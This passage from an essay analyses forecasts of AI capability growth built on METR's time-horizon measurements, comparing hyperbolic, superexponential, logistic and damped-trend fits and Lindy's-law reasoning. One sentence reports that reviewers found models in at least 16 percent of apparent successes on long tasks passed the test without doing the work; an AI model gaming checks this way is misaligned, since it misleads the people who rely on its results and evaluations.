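where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person L hours. The horizon is the L at which p is one half, which is 2^(a/b). Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 (METR's first estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes).

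Soon after GPT-5 came out, a user of the forum LessWrong fitted these horizons with the formula

H = C/(t₀ − t)^q,

the general hyperbola of the 1960 population forecast with q in place of k. The author tried several values of q. Each gave a different pole, and a different date for the first month-long horizon.

| Exponent q | Horizon of one month | Pole date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 | 6 November 2025 |
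| 2 | early April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | late July 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | mid-October 2026 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | mid-December 2026 | 11 December 2027 |

The pole moves about half a year later for each unit added to q, because the growth rate on such a curve is q divided by the time left. Any curve that fits the latest models must have roughly the right growth rate at the end of the record, so the time left must be roughly q divided by that rate. An exponential fitted to the same horizons grew at 1.84 per year, so each unit of q should add about 1/1.84 of a year, or 198 days. The steps in the table are between 181 and 196 days. Because the data determined the growth rate, the date of infinity depended almost entirely on the choice of q.

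The error kept falling until q reached 40. By the same arithmetic, that exponent puts the pole in the mid-2040s and makes the curve almost an ordinary exponential. The author kept q at or below 3, partly because such exponents in physics are usually near 1, and partly because they expected that a model able to do month-long tasks could soon do any cognitive task, which would put the pole only a few months later. The author credited this second idea to Nikola Jurkovic, a METR researcher, who replied that he had not meant it.

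### gjm's correction

At first the hyperbolas seemed to fit much better than the exponential. With q = 2 the total squared error was 0.209, against 1.29 for the exponential. Another user, gjm, looked at the code and found that the two fits were not comparable. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had then scored both on the horizons.

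As with the razors, the scale determines which errors count most. Fitting an exponential to the logarithms makes it more accurate on older and much weaker models but less accurate on GPT-5, which worsens its score on the raw scale.

When gjm fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential's error was 0.107, about half that of the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fit the logarithms of the horizons better. The post's author agreed and added a correction at the top. METR had already reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an exponential fits the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola.

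gjm found that a double exponential and an S-curve each fit about as well as the exponential, so the fit doesn't settle what comes next. The double exponential eventually rises much faster than the exponential, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. gjm was willing to use the exponential for short-term forecasts but advised extreme caution beyond that.

### Three poles have passed

Three of the five pole dates have passed, the first on 6 November 2025. According to Lee, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the following month, had a horizon of about six hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, two days after the second pole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) puts the model's 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, at about four hours. In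 METR's first estimates for GPT-5, the 50 percent horizon was 5.5 times the 80 percent one. The same ratio would give Mythos Preview a 50 percent horizon of about 22 hours.

METR published its latest results five days after the third pole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially and that models were weaker on tasks needing judgment. That rules out q = 3 as well. The curve with q = 4 required month-long tasks by October, which looks too fast, since a chart by Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, about one working week. But Todd extrapolated that figure from another index because METR's own tasks no longer produced reliable measurements.

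METR needs both tasks that a model usually fails and tasks it usually completes to locate the 50 percent point. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The 95 percent interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its page gives no horizon for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 or Claude Opus 4.7.

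Small choices in the analysis matter more in this range. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Reviewers also judged that in at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the model had passed the test without doing the work.

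The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, some of which are experts' guesses. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length, which might arise if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

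Extending the trend from Opus 4.6 at 129 days per doubling gives about 60 hours for early December 2026. Starting from the two ends of Opus 4.6's interval gives 25 hours and about 340 hours. Both the exponential and a hyperbola with a pole several years away can fall well within that range.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, but measurement remains difficult. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

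### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known AI forecast with a pole is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in spring 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An appendix by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimates when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

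One of their two methods extends METR's 80 percent horizon from 15 minutes, the level of the best model in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic gave about 40 percent probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40 percent to a curve they called superexponential, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next 3.65. Infinitely many doublings then take

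4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

so the horizon is infinite around the end of 2028.

The formula for the curve follows from the same series. After n doublings the time elapsed is 45(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so 0.9ⁿ equals 1 − t/45. Solving for n and multiplying the starting horizon by 2ⁿ gives

H = 15 minutes/(1 − t/45)^6.58.

The exponent is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9, or about 6.58, so this is the LessWrong formula again with q = 6.58. The amount by which each doubling time shrinks determines q, and a smaller reduction gives a larger q and a later pole.

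The next table compares this curve with an exponential that doubles every 4.5 months. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| 80 percent horizon | Doublings | Months, shrinking doublings | Months, fixed doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| 1.5 working months | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 10 working years | 16 | 37 | 73 |
| infinite | – | 45 | never |

Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought it would need one of 10 years. That disagreement shifts the forecast by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than eight months if each doubling is faster than the last, because the accelerating curve meets almost any requirement shortly before it reaches infinity. The starting point hardly matters on that curve either. A model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, one 60-billionth of 15 minutes, would also pass every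 finite horizon within 45 months.

### Reasons for the shrinking doublings

Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons for the curve. The most interesting was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be only half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because a person who can manage a week's work needs few new skills to manage a year's. Each of these stretches is between five and six doublings, and 0.9 raised to that power is a little over a half, so the claim matches the 10 percent.

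They also pointed to METR's recent data, in which the doubling time was 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months since 2019. Their third argument was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. Finally, they thought an AI better than any human should perhaps have an infinite horizon, but they were unsure. The model added the expected effect of AI speeding up AI research separately to every curve, including the exponential, so that effect was not one of their reasons.

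In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published a long critique. titotal doubted that year-long jobs are so much like week-long ones, since beginners can do many week-long jobs by following tutorials, while year-long jobs tend to need years of experience. A recent speed-up is evidence for faster growth, but many curves would produce one. The argument about earlier releases counted against faster growth, because if the delay between training and release has been shrinking, models were released closer together than they were trained, and part of the speed-up is an illusion. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

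titotal also ran the model backward. With the added effect of AI on research, it implied that progress in 2025 was more than 60 percent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the help researchers had received from AI in that period was 3 to 30 percent. The size of the reduction, 10 percent, had no uncertainty attached, although few numbers in the model mattered more. And a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which others had shared as the forecast, used 15 percent and did not come from the model at all.

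To show how little the data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two curves to METR's time horizons. Both curves grow faster than exponentially and have three adjustable constants, and by eye they fit the data equally well. One reached infinity before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

I think titotal was right that the curve was poorly supported, but it still turned out close to the truth for a while. The *AI 2027* graph had the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve, since no model seemed likely to do eight times better that year. None did, but Mythos Preview was at about four hours by the following spring. METR listed the model with the 15-minute horizon in April 2025 and Mythos Preview 13 months later, which is slightly ahead of both columns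 in the table. The columns are less than three months apart at four hours, so the result doesn't help us choose between them.

### Later versions of the forecast

Lifland read a draft of the critique and corrected several errors, but still disagreed about method. He and his colleagues had never given 2027 as their median, only as a plausible year. They preferred their second method, in which the horizon is one stage and the rest are their own estimates of several further obstacles. This method depends less on the shape of the curve and more on judgment. titotal found that the simulation never used the second method's curve for a research benchmark and instead used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

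In a revised model, Lifland let the 10 percent vary and moved the median for a superhuman coder to 2030. Growth could now begin as an ordinary exponential and switch, at a randomly chosen horizon, to doublings that each took less time than the last. The probability of an eventual switch was about 90 percent. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that model with one that includes a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. With the setting at no change, the automated coder did not arrive until 2042, so the forecast still depended heavily on an assumption that could not be checked against the record of horizons.

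By November 2026 Kokotajlo was saying that an intelligence explosion would come in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) links that change of mood among safety researchers mainly to a METR report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and found that scores on its internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They attributed most of this to AI.

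Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Even at face value, the result shows a line that became steeper only once. Five points on a closely related index correspond to about one doubling of the 80 percent horizon, so a steady rise on the index means exponential growth in the horizon. A rise 1.9 times as fast cuts the doubling time nearly in half. For the horizon to reach infinity at a finite date, the doubling time would have to be cut again and again, at ever shorter intervals. Anthropic's report is better evidence for a feedback loop than any fitted curve, because it examines whether AI is speeding up the research, but it does not give a date.

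### What an infinite time horizon would mean

On METR's definition, an infinite horizon means much less than unlimited intelligence. Suppose an AI agent makes task-ruining mistakes at random, at a fixed rate per hour of human work. Engineers would describe this agent by its *mean time between failures*, which is 1 divided by the failure rate. The 50 percent horizon is 0.69 times that. Now suppose the failure rate falls in a straight line from eight per 100 hours to zero over four years.

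| Years left | Failures per 100 hours | Mean time between failures | 50 percent horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12.5 hours | 8.7 hours | 4% |
| 2 | 4 | 25 hours | 17 hours | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 50 hours | 35 hours | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 500 hours | 347 hours | 92% |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The horizon follows an exact hyperbola and goes to infinity. Over the same four years the success rate climbs to 100 percent and stops, because there is nothing left to improve. Both columns describe the same agent. (A failure rate of exactly zero is no more believable than a sprint time of zero. If the rate halved every year instead, the horizon would double every year and never reach infinity.)

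The horizon can also become infinite for a model that still fails some tasks. In METR's formula, b measures how much harder longer tasks are for the model. If b were zero, length would make no difference, so a model that succeeded on 60 percent of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50 percent horizon and no 80 percent horizon. A model that solved every task in METR's collection would also push the estimated horizon toward infinity, unless the statistician constrained the fit, but this would show only that the tasks were too easy.

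These cases differ from cases like population in what the world would be like at the pole. At the pole of a population curve there would be infinitely many people, all needing food, however a demographer writes the number. That is a singularity of the thing measured, and it could not happen. A failure rate of zero means that an agent makes no mistakes on a certain kind of task, which could happen, at least approximately, without anything in the world becoming infinite, so the singularity is only in the scale. The possibility of rescaling a curve proves little by itself, because a change of scale can make any pole look harmless, as plotting 1/N did for razors.

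Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes people, without fixing the shape of the curve in advance. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty was nearly constant between 2 and 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a steady pace would have passed through the flat range quickly and seemed to accelerate.

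This bears directly on *AI 2027*'s claim that a year's work takes few skills beyond those needed for a week's. If so, difficulty should level off again for very long tasks, and the time horizon should rise sharply once models reach that range. Nguyen and Fithian's relation between task length and difficulty has no second flat stretch. But METR's collection at the time had few tasks longer than a working day, so the claim remains untested.

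A defender of the *AI 2027* curve can accept all this and still expect a pole. Suppose AI's underlying ability rises steadily, and at some finite level it matches people on tasks of every length. A scale that measures AI by the longest tasks on which it keeps up with people must then go to infinity at that level, even if progress is ordinary. The pole would mark a real and very important event. METR's horizon differs slightly from such a scale because it measures absolute success rather than success relative to people. People also fail more often on longer tasks, as Lifland and Jurkovic noted, so an AI that equaled them at every length could still have a finite horizon.

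The event would also be limited to the kind of work the scale measures. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can mark. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, AI agents complete about 80 percent of real requests that would take a person nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a problem, and someone familiar with it may need only a tenth as long. OpenAI's 16-minute figure already allows for vague requests and faulty tools, so they do not explain the rest of the gap there. In METR's November tests, models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

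## The argument that every trend must flatten

People who doubt the curves fitted to AI progress often reply that no exponential goes on forever, so this one will soon level off. The premise is the impossibility argument again, and it is sound, but concluding that growth will level off soon also requires a premise about how near the ceiling is. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a 2026 blog post, argues that if growth is logistic, AI will improve more slowly from now on and then plateau. On a logistic curve, each year adds more than the year before until the inflection point, where the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so the post's conclusion follows only if AI has already reached that point.

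### Two ceilings a thousandfold apart

Take two logistic curves that both start at 1 and at first double every year. One levels off at 1,000 and the other at 1,000,000. With a ceiling of K, the value after t years is

y = K·2^t/(2^t + K − 1).

| Years | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.94 | 8.00 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 1.03 |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 2.02 |
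| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 33 |
| 20 | 999 | 511,856 | 512 |

After five years the curves differ by 3 percent, and after fifteen by a factor of 33.

A logistic curve falls short of the exponential it started on by a fraction of about y/K, so at 3 percent of its ceiling it is about 3 percent below the exponential. The population estimates behind the 1960 doomsday forecast had a typical error of 7 percent. With errors that large, a ceiling is hardly detectable until the quantity reaches 7 percent of it, when the ceiling is less than four doublings away. If the latest measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, as METR's longest time horizons easily could, the ceiling can go undetected until the inflection point.

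Even this assumes that the curve is logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, treat the general case by writing growth as

dy/dt = k·H(y)·y.

H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. On a logistic curve, H falls linearly as y grows, right from the start, so three exact measurements would be enough to find the ceiling. But H could stay at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and then start to fall. Growth would then be exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many exact measurements taken before it would contain no information about the ceiling.

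Early data can easily fail to show where a trend will level off. The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, and if other people respond to it differently, early sales won't show how many of them will eventually buy it. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population made up of two groups. The groups differed in immunity and incubation time, yet case numbers in the two epidemics were the same for 18 days before diverging sharply. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will still produce a ceiling, but only because the formula makes the second half of the curve mirror the first.

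### Why the bend always seems to be now

Fitted S-curves also tend to flatten too early. According to Sandberg and colleagues, they usually put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In another of their simulated epidemics, the estimated inflection point moved later with the forecast date until the real one occurred.

Part of the reason is probably that a logistic curve can only bend downward from its initial exponential. If the last few data points happen to be low, least squares puts the ceiling just ahead. If they happen to be high, the best-fitting ceiling is infinitely far away, and the forecaster reports an exponential instead. So when a fit does give a ceiling, it tends to be a near one. Pedersen's search for pole dates had a similar selection effect in the opposite direction, since only a series that bent upward gave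 a pole within the search range.

Forecasters can keep wrongly predicting a peak for decades, as they have with oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have kept announcing an imminent world peak ever since, while production rose. They had plenty of data and a good reason to expect a peak, because oil is finite. A COVID-19 forecast failed much faster. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak that October, with a total of 14.12 million infections, but a year later the count was at least ten times as high.

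Sandberg and colleagues recommend finding out as much as possible about the process behind the data. This is good advice, but their demonstration of it is weaker than it looks. They estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its early part, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But their method assumed, before seeing the data, that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, so the method would have given the right answer even if the data had contained no information about the ceiling.

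Their practical advice doesn't depend on that experiment. They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound if damping gets stronger at least in proportion to the level. Theodore Modis, who fitted a logistic curve to Kurzweil's milestones, recommends making several fits that weight the data differently and keeping the one with the highest ceiling.

### Birth rates and solar panels

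Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten has a "hall of fame" of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would flatten, including the United Nations for its birth rate projections. In countries where birth rates had been falling steadily, the UN repeatedly projected that the decline would slow almost at once, but it continued. The UN was right that the decline has to stop somewhere, since a birth rate can't go below zero. In South Korea it may have stopped in 2025, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling. A forecaster who predicts a bend every year will eventually be right, but that success is little evidence that the method works.

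Solar power is another example. A chart by the researcher A.E. Hoekstra compares actual solar installations with those projected in successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. Each edition projected that installations would level off or even decline, but they kept growing every year. The agency describes these projections as scenarios that assume certain policies, not as forecasts. That is a fair defense of any one edition, but it doesn't explain why so many were wrong in the same direction.

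Alexander picked these examples for their absurdity, as humorists picked razors, so they don't show how often experts flatten a trend too early.

### The Wharton S-curve

Three University of Pennsylvania researchers, usually called the Wharton team, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). They used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their least-squares fit placed the curve's inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025.

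METR explains that it doesn't fit a logistic curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues objected that METR had ruled out an early plateau without showing the evidence.

Their paper plots the ceiling without giving its value, but the date of the inflection point puts a rough limit on it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the scale they used, so the ceiling must have been below twice that, or about four and a half hours.

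The mean squared errors are a poor guide to whether the logistic fits better than METR's exponential. The logistic's error is 27 and the exponential's is 340, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But, as with the LessWrong hyperbola, the score favors the curve fitted to the raw horizons, and METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. They also tried a more flexible exponential model that contains the ordinary exponential as a special case, and its error was eight times larger than the ordinary one's because they had fitted it to a third quantity.

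New models soon passed the ceiling, and one had arguably done so before the paper came out on 9 February 2026. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December, and *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* gives a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The paper's list of models omits Opus 4.5. Eleven days after publication, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours even after METR corrected its estimate. The interval METR first gave ran from 6 to 98 hours, as Fanatical Futurist (2026) reported. METR had by then switched to a new set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon is 3 hours, but the ceiling would still be below six hours on that scale.

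The team also modeled a language model's horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a factor for "reasoning", the step-by-step working that companies began training models to do in 2024. Each of the two followed its own S-curve. When several S-curves are multiplied and one levels off, the others can keep the product growing almost exponentially, and the product levels off only after they all have. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record similarly. Propellers and then several kinds of jet engine each reached a limit, and the record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometers an hour when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

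In this model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026, then flattened. By then both forecasts were too low. At the seven-month doubling time the team attributed to METR, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's level to between seven and nine hours by that July, depending on the set of tasks, but Opus 4.6 had already passed nine hours in February.

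To its credit, the team called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either view. They wrote that everything depended on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning was coming, which no one can learn from a curve fit. The version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, is less cautious. Its full title states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially", and its abstract still says the inflection point has passed.

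A fuller analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports the cautious version of the argument. It fitted four growth curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, using the same statistical model of task difficulty for each: one exponential, one accelerating, one that could be either, and one that leveled off. All four fit about equally well. On average, the exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the accelerating curve in November 2027, while the curve that leveled off almost never reached one. The paper also fitted a model with a finite-time singularity, in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely differed from the starting assumption, so METR's results contained almost no information about it.

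Forecasts based on the exponential were also too low in 2026. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls their forecast from that January. The trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher predicted 24 hours in case growth had sped up, but within weeks that estimate looked too low.

### Where damping does help

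Forecasting competitions are a better guide to how often trends flatten, because the organizers collect the series before anyone knows which method will do well. The M3 competition, published in 2000, had 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics, and the M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000. One common method estimates the current level of a series and its current trend and extends the trend in a straight line. A *damped* version shrinks the trend at every step. If the level is ℓ and the trend adds b per period, its forecast for h periods ahead is

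ℓ + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)·b,

where φ is a number slightly below 1. In both competitions the damped version was more accurate on average than the straight line.

This supports the argument that trends flatten. Part of any measured trend is noise, and some of its causes will fade, so a forecaster who knows nothing about a series does better to expect somewhat less growth than the recent past suggests. But the competitions tested short forecasts, up to 18 months ahead for monthly series and six years for yearly ones.

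Damping doesn't show where the ceiling is either. If a quantity is now doubling every year and φ applies to its logarithm, the doublings still to come add up to φ/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.8, that is four doublings, or 16 times the present level. If φ is 0.98, it is 49 doublings, or more than 500 trillion times the present level. A few years of noisy data aren't enough to tell which value is right. The *AI 2027* curve also used a geometric series, but to fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time. Damping with φ = 0.9 gives 10 percent fewer doublings each year, so only nine more ever occur.

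Technology trends seem to flatten less readily than the series in the competitions. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested several formulas on the costs and output of 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the data available by then and checked the forecasts against what followed. *Wright's law*, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. A generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was close behind.

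Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where Q is total production so far, and Q grows as e^(gt), cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. The two laws make different predictions when production slows. Wright's law then predicts that cost will fall more slowly too, even if the technology itself has no ceiling. A forecaster who trusts Wright's law can look for signs of the slowdown in factories and order books, which give much earlier warning than a small change in the cost curve.

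In 2016 Farmer and François Lafond modeled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks around a steady exponential fall. Their forecast errors grew with the distance ahead roughly as the model predicted, without the model having to assume that every trend flattens. These collections probably favor successful technologies, since few people keep cost records for one that stalled. They also track costs, while AI time horizons measure something else, so it's unclear whether AI progress belongs with them or with the business series.

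### How long an unexplained trend should last

Astral Codex Ten proposes *Lindy's law* as the default for a trend that nobody understands. Under this law, the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, so it was seven years old when the essay came out in May 2026. He puts the chance of it ending within two years of that date at 22 percent.

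The figure follows from one formula. If a trend has lasted t₀ years, the chance that its total length will exceed T years is t₀/T. For a seven-year-old trend to last more than nine years, the chance is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two more is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22 percent.

The median total length is the T for which 7/T is one half. That is 14 years, or seven more.

Alexander writes that a trend lasts about as long again "on average", but under this formula seven more years is the median and the mean is infinite. The mean remaining time is the area under 7/T from T = 7 onward, which is 7 ln(T/7) up to any limit T and grows without bound. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that no single formula can make both the mean and the median remaining time equal to the past length. For the mean to be seven more years, the chance of lasting beyond T has to be (7/T)². The median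 is then only 2.9 more years, and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40 percent. The default therefore depends on whether "about as long again" refers to the mean or the median.

The formula goes back to 1969, when the astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was an even chance that it came in the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, the Wall would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later. In 1993 Gott applied the method to the 44 plays then running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within their 95 percent intervals. Ord reaches the same result another way. If a trend has the same unknown chance of ending every year, each year it survives is evidence that the chance is small. The expected remaining time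 therefore grows, even though the trend's actual chance of ending has not changed.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, is unimpressed by Gott's successes because the intervals are so wide that almost any outcome falls inside them. The formula gives a woman turning 50 a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves also found a mistake in the argument about the Wall. Gott knew that it had gone up in 1961, so the visit was not at an unknown point in its history. Learning the Wall's age should only have ruled out lifetimes shorter than eight years, leaving Gott's other expectations unchanged. The formula is correct only for someone who knows of no relevant timescale, such as a human lifespan. Forecasters do know relevant timescales for AI, including how long data centers take to build and how fast companies can keep raising their spending.

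Ord explains how an estimate can be wrong for nearly everyone and still look well calibrated. Suppose that every year, people estimate that they will live as many more years as they have already lived. Half of the estimates will be too low and half too high, because everyone is too pessimistic until the midpoint of life and too optimistic after it. Yet the rule is useless to a 70-year-old, because it implies a lifespan of 140. A forecaster who applies the rule to a trend has the same problem, but doesn't know the trend's normal lifespan.

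The start date causes the most trouble in practice.

| Start of the AI trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when the deep learning boom began | 14 years | 13% | 2040 |
| 2017, the earliest date in Alexander's essay | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| early 2024 | about 2.3 years | 47% | 2028 |

The last row best matches Alexander's wording, because the essay measures the time since a trend last changed. METR's chart has a well-known kink. Korenblit, commenting on the analysis of the four trajectories, fitted two straight lines to the chart, which met in early 2024, with a much steeper slope afterward. Two lines fit only slightly better than one, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". But if the kink is real, the trend has an almost even chance of ending by the spring of 2028 under the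 rule.

The change in 2024 was also a speed-up. The formula gives the chance that a trend will end, whether growth speeds up or slows down, so the 22 percent is not the chance that AI progress will flatten.

Earlier trends show how much the choice of start date matters. Applied to razors in 2006 and counting from the first Gillette, the rule would have predicted that the number of blades would keep rising until 2109. Counting from the three-blade razor of 1998 would have given 2014, close to the last increase in 2015. For world population, no reasonable start date would have worked. By 1960, growth had followed Yakovenko's later curve for 267 years, so under the rule that pattern had less than a 2 percent chance of ending within five years. The growth rate peaked almost immediately.

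METR's trend grows so fast that a small difference in when it ends greatly changes the final time horizon. At one doubling every 129 days, two more years would multiply the horizon by about 50, taking it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to roughly three and a half months of work. Seven more years would multiply it by about 900,000, to more than 5,000 years of work. A horizon of one working month is less than four doublings above Opus 4.6, and the trend would reach it by about June 2027.
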